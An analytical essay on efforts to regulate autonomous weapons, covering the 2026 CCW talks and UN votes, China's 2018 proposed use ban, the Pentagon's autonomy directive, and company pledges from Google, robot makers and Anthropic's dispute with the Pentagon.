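The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) took a proposal to open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons to the November review conference. The chair suggested two years of talks on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

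Governments accepted the chair's timetable but not the commitment. A group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak, Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Russia had already held up the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

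Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the end of the November conference, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel did not, arguing that existing humanitarian law, which already requires armies to spare civilians, is sufficient. The Red Cross replies that this law does not deal adequately with the particular risks of these weapons.

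Both sides of that argument are concerned with protecting people in a war rather than preventing one. The experts' new mandate is similar. According to Anews, it covers how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside "other possible measures". If two swarms met over an empty stretch of sea and fired on each other by mistake, they might break no rule about civilians, yet this is the accident Altmann and Sauer fear most. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can predict. The first ban would not cover a swarm that attacks missile launchers, and the second would restrain that swarm only if negotiators counted the enemy's reactions among a weapon's effects.

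The Geneva decision has so far had no measurable effect on the risk of war, because it has not changed any army's weapons or plans. It may matter later, since a text finished in 2028 could become a protocol, and governments sometimes adjust their programmes when they expect a rule. The delay is also harmful if armies come to depend on the weapons before then. Campaigners and officials disagree about how close that is. The Straits Times quotes a campaigner who points to media reports of fully autonomous systems in early use in Ukraine, while experts cited by IBTimes UK saw no evidence yet that anyone was using such weapons to kill.

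### Which rivals voted for talks

On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the conference ended, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations. The vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

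Support looks much weaker among states that have reason to fear each other. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the resolution, and China and Iran abstained. This means that neither side voted for negotiations in three pairs of rivals: the United States and Russia, the United States and China, and Israel and Iran. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, but India voted against a milder resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024.

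The number of votes in favour has hardly changed in four years, with 164 in committee in 2023, 166 in the Assembly in 2024 and 164 there in 2025. The first of these resolutions addressed the risk of war. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* summarizes its concerns about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, but the resolution asked for little more than a report. Support held steady as the request grew from a report to negotiations. The United States, however, voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and against those of 2025 and 2026, under President Trump.

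The 2024 abstentions give some support to critics who think pledges endanger exposed states. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the 15 states that abstained. All six border Russia or Ukraine, and none had abstained the year before. Fear of Russia is a plausible reason, but some governments also preferred to keep the subject in Geneva, and the votes alone don't show which reason mattered.

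Supporters could avoid the Geneva veto by negotiating outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined that treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did, but they announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the danger from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could have strict terms but no members among the states whose fears of one another matter most.

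Governments also vote against promises they have already made. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Nine states voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and the United States had repeated the pledge with China in 2024. The resolution also mentioned the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers dislike, so their votes don't prove that they have changed their minds about human control.

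### China's offer to ban use

In April 2018 China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted a short protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. The two actions are consistent, since a state can want nobody to use a weapon and still want to understand it or have it ready.

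The offer was narrower than it sounded, because of what China counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. A Chinese working paper from the same month listed five basic characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human takes part at any stage of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of circumstances or targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what humans expect.

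A swarm that can be switched off does not meet the third test, and a swarm that attacks only radar stations probably does not meet the fourth. Few generals would want a weapon that met all five, so the ban would have restricted China very little and done little to reassure its rivals.

In a crisis between China and the United States over Taiwan, even a broad ban on using autonomous weapons would do little to reassure either side, because both would still have them. The ban would be more useful to a government worried about a mistake in peacetime, when both sides would still be following it.

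No government accepted the offer, and China has not pressed it hard. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that Beijing is deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument once conditions have matured. A state might behave this way because it hopes to slow its rivals while keeping its own options, or because it wants a ban but doubts that the United States would comply.

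### The American directive

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not ban autonomous weapons, though it is often mistaken for a ban. The January 2023 version requires the armed forces to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that finds its own targets, so a person does not have to approve each one.

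The directive's main restraint is that senior officials must review and approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised ones that defend a base or ship against sudden missile attacks.

This restraint binds an organization that can build the weapons, and it has lasted through three changes of president. But the Pentagon can amend it without asking Congress or any other country, and Trump has already ordered an update.

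The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons might have slowed some weapons or made others safer, but nobody outside the Pentagon can tell because it does not publish the cases. A rival government therefore cannot distinguish a review that stops dangerous weapons from one that approves everything, so it has little reason to relax.

### Researchers and robot makers

The pledge most directly concerned with the risk of war came from researchers. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 people and more than 160 companies and organizations signed at first. The signatories called the weapons dangerously destabilizing and warned that one group acting alone could start an arms race.

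The signers included Google's DeepMind, its founders, and Elon Musk, but not the big arms manufacturers. An army that wanted the weapons could therefore still buy them, or hire some of the many engineers who had not signed. The pledge has no inspectors and no penalty except embarrassment. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that two of Musk's companies, SpaceX and xAI, had entered a Pentagon contest for drone swarms that obey spoken orders. This would break the pledge only if the drones chose their own targets, and outsiders don't know whether they would.

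Refusals by individuals could still matter if enough of those individuals had rare skills. If an army needs only one of five laboratories, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is 33 per cent. With ten laboratories it is 11 per cent. The real chance may be lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the laboratories that remain.

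Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics in the United States and Unitree in China, made a different promise in October 2022. They would not put weapons on their general-purpose robots, and would try to find out whether customers meant to. This is the only one of these company pledges that deliberately joined firms from both leading rivals. But in May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise in Cambodia with rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree's. Unitree said that it did not sell to the army, which can be true even if the robots were its own, since anyone can buy them through a dealer and attach a gun. People appear to have controlled these robots remotely, so the episode concerns armed robots rather than autonomous ones, but it shows that a maker's promise does little to restrain how people use a product that anyone can order.

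### Google's promise, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video project. Google said it would not renew the contract. In June it published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said Google would go on working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

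The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for a targeting system that grew out of Maven. There is no sign that China's armed forces or companies made a similar promise in response to Google's.

Google removed the list of forbidden uses from its AI principles in February 2025. In a post explaining the change, James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new principles still mention human oversight and international law. Hassabis signed the researchers' pledge in 2018. The change does not by itself break that pledge, because a company can make weapons that a person controls.

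Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons lasted less than seven years. It ended because the market had changed, without any rival breaking a pledge. By July 2025 the Pentagon was offering Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The promise probably had almost no effect on the risk of war, because it covered one firm that had supplied software for analysing video, and others went on developing that software. No one has tried to measure the effect.

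### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes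 and would not let any company dictate its operational decisions.

Taken at their word, the two sides agreed on what the Pentagon should not do for now but disagreed about who could hold it to that. Parnell's assurance went further than the directive, which lets the department build autonomous weapons after a review.

Anthropic let the Pentagon's deadline pass on 27 February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, allowing six months for the change, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally used for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

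On the night of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI said its contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition depends on the directive, which the department can rewrite. Supplying the models only through the cloud was a better safeguard, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model running in a data centre.

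The refusal could have delayed the Pentagon by roughly six months at most, the time allowed for replacing Claude. The delay to autonomous weapons was probably shorter, since drones generally find their targets with smaller, specialized software from other firms. The refusal also depended on a judgment that the models weren't reliable enough, and that reason will weaken as they improve.

Anthropic's refusal put a contract and much of its government business at risk, which was strong evidence that the company meant what it said. But a Chinese planner wants to know what the American government intends, and the government had just punished a supplier for insisting on a written limit. Parnell's assurance was weaker evidence, because the government gave up nothing by offering it. The dispute may therefore have made the United States look less restrained than if Anthropic had never asked for the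 exception.

That is a guess, but researchers could check it. Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo as an extension of American power, so they may also have discussed Google's withdrawal from Maven, its reversal in 2025 and Anthropic's refusal. If they took these as signs of how the Pentagon would behave, company pledges affect a rival's expectations, for better or worse. If they ignored them, the sceptics are right about company pledges, whatever the outcome of the talks in Geneva.
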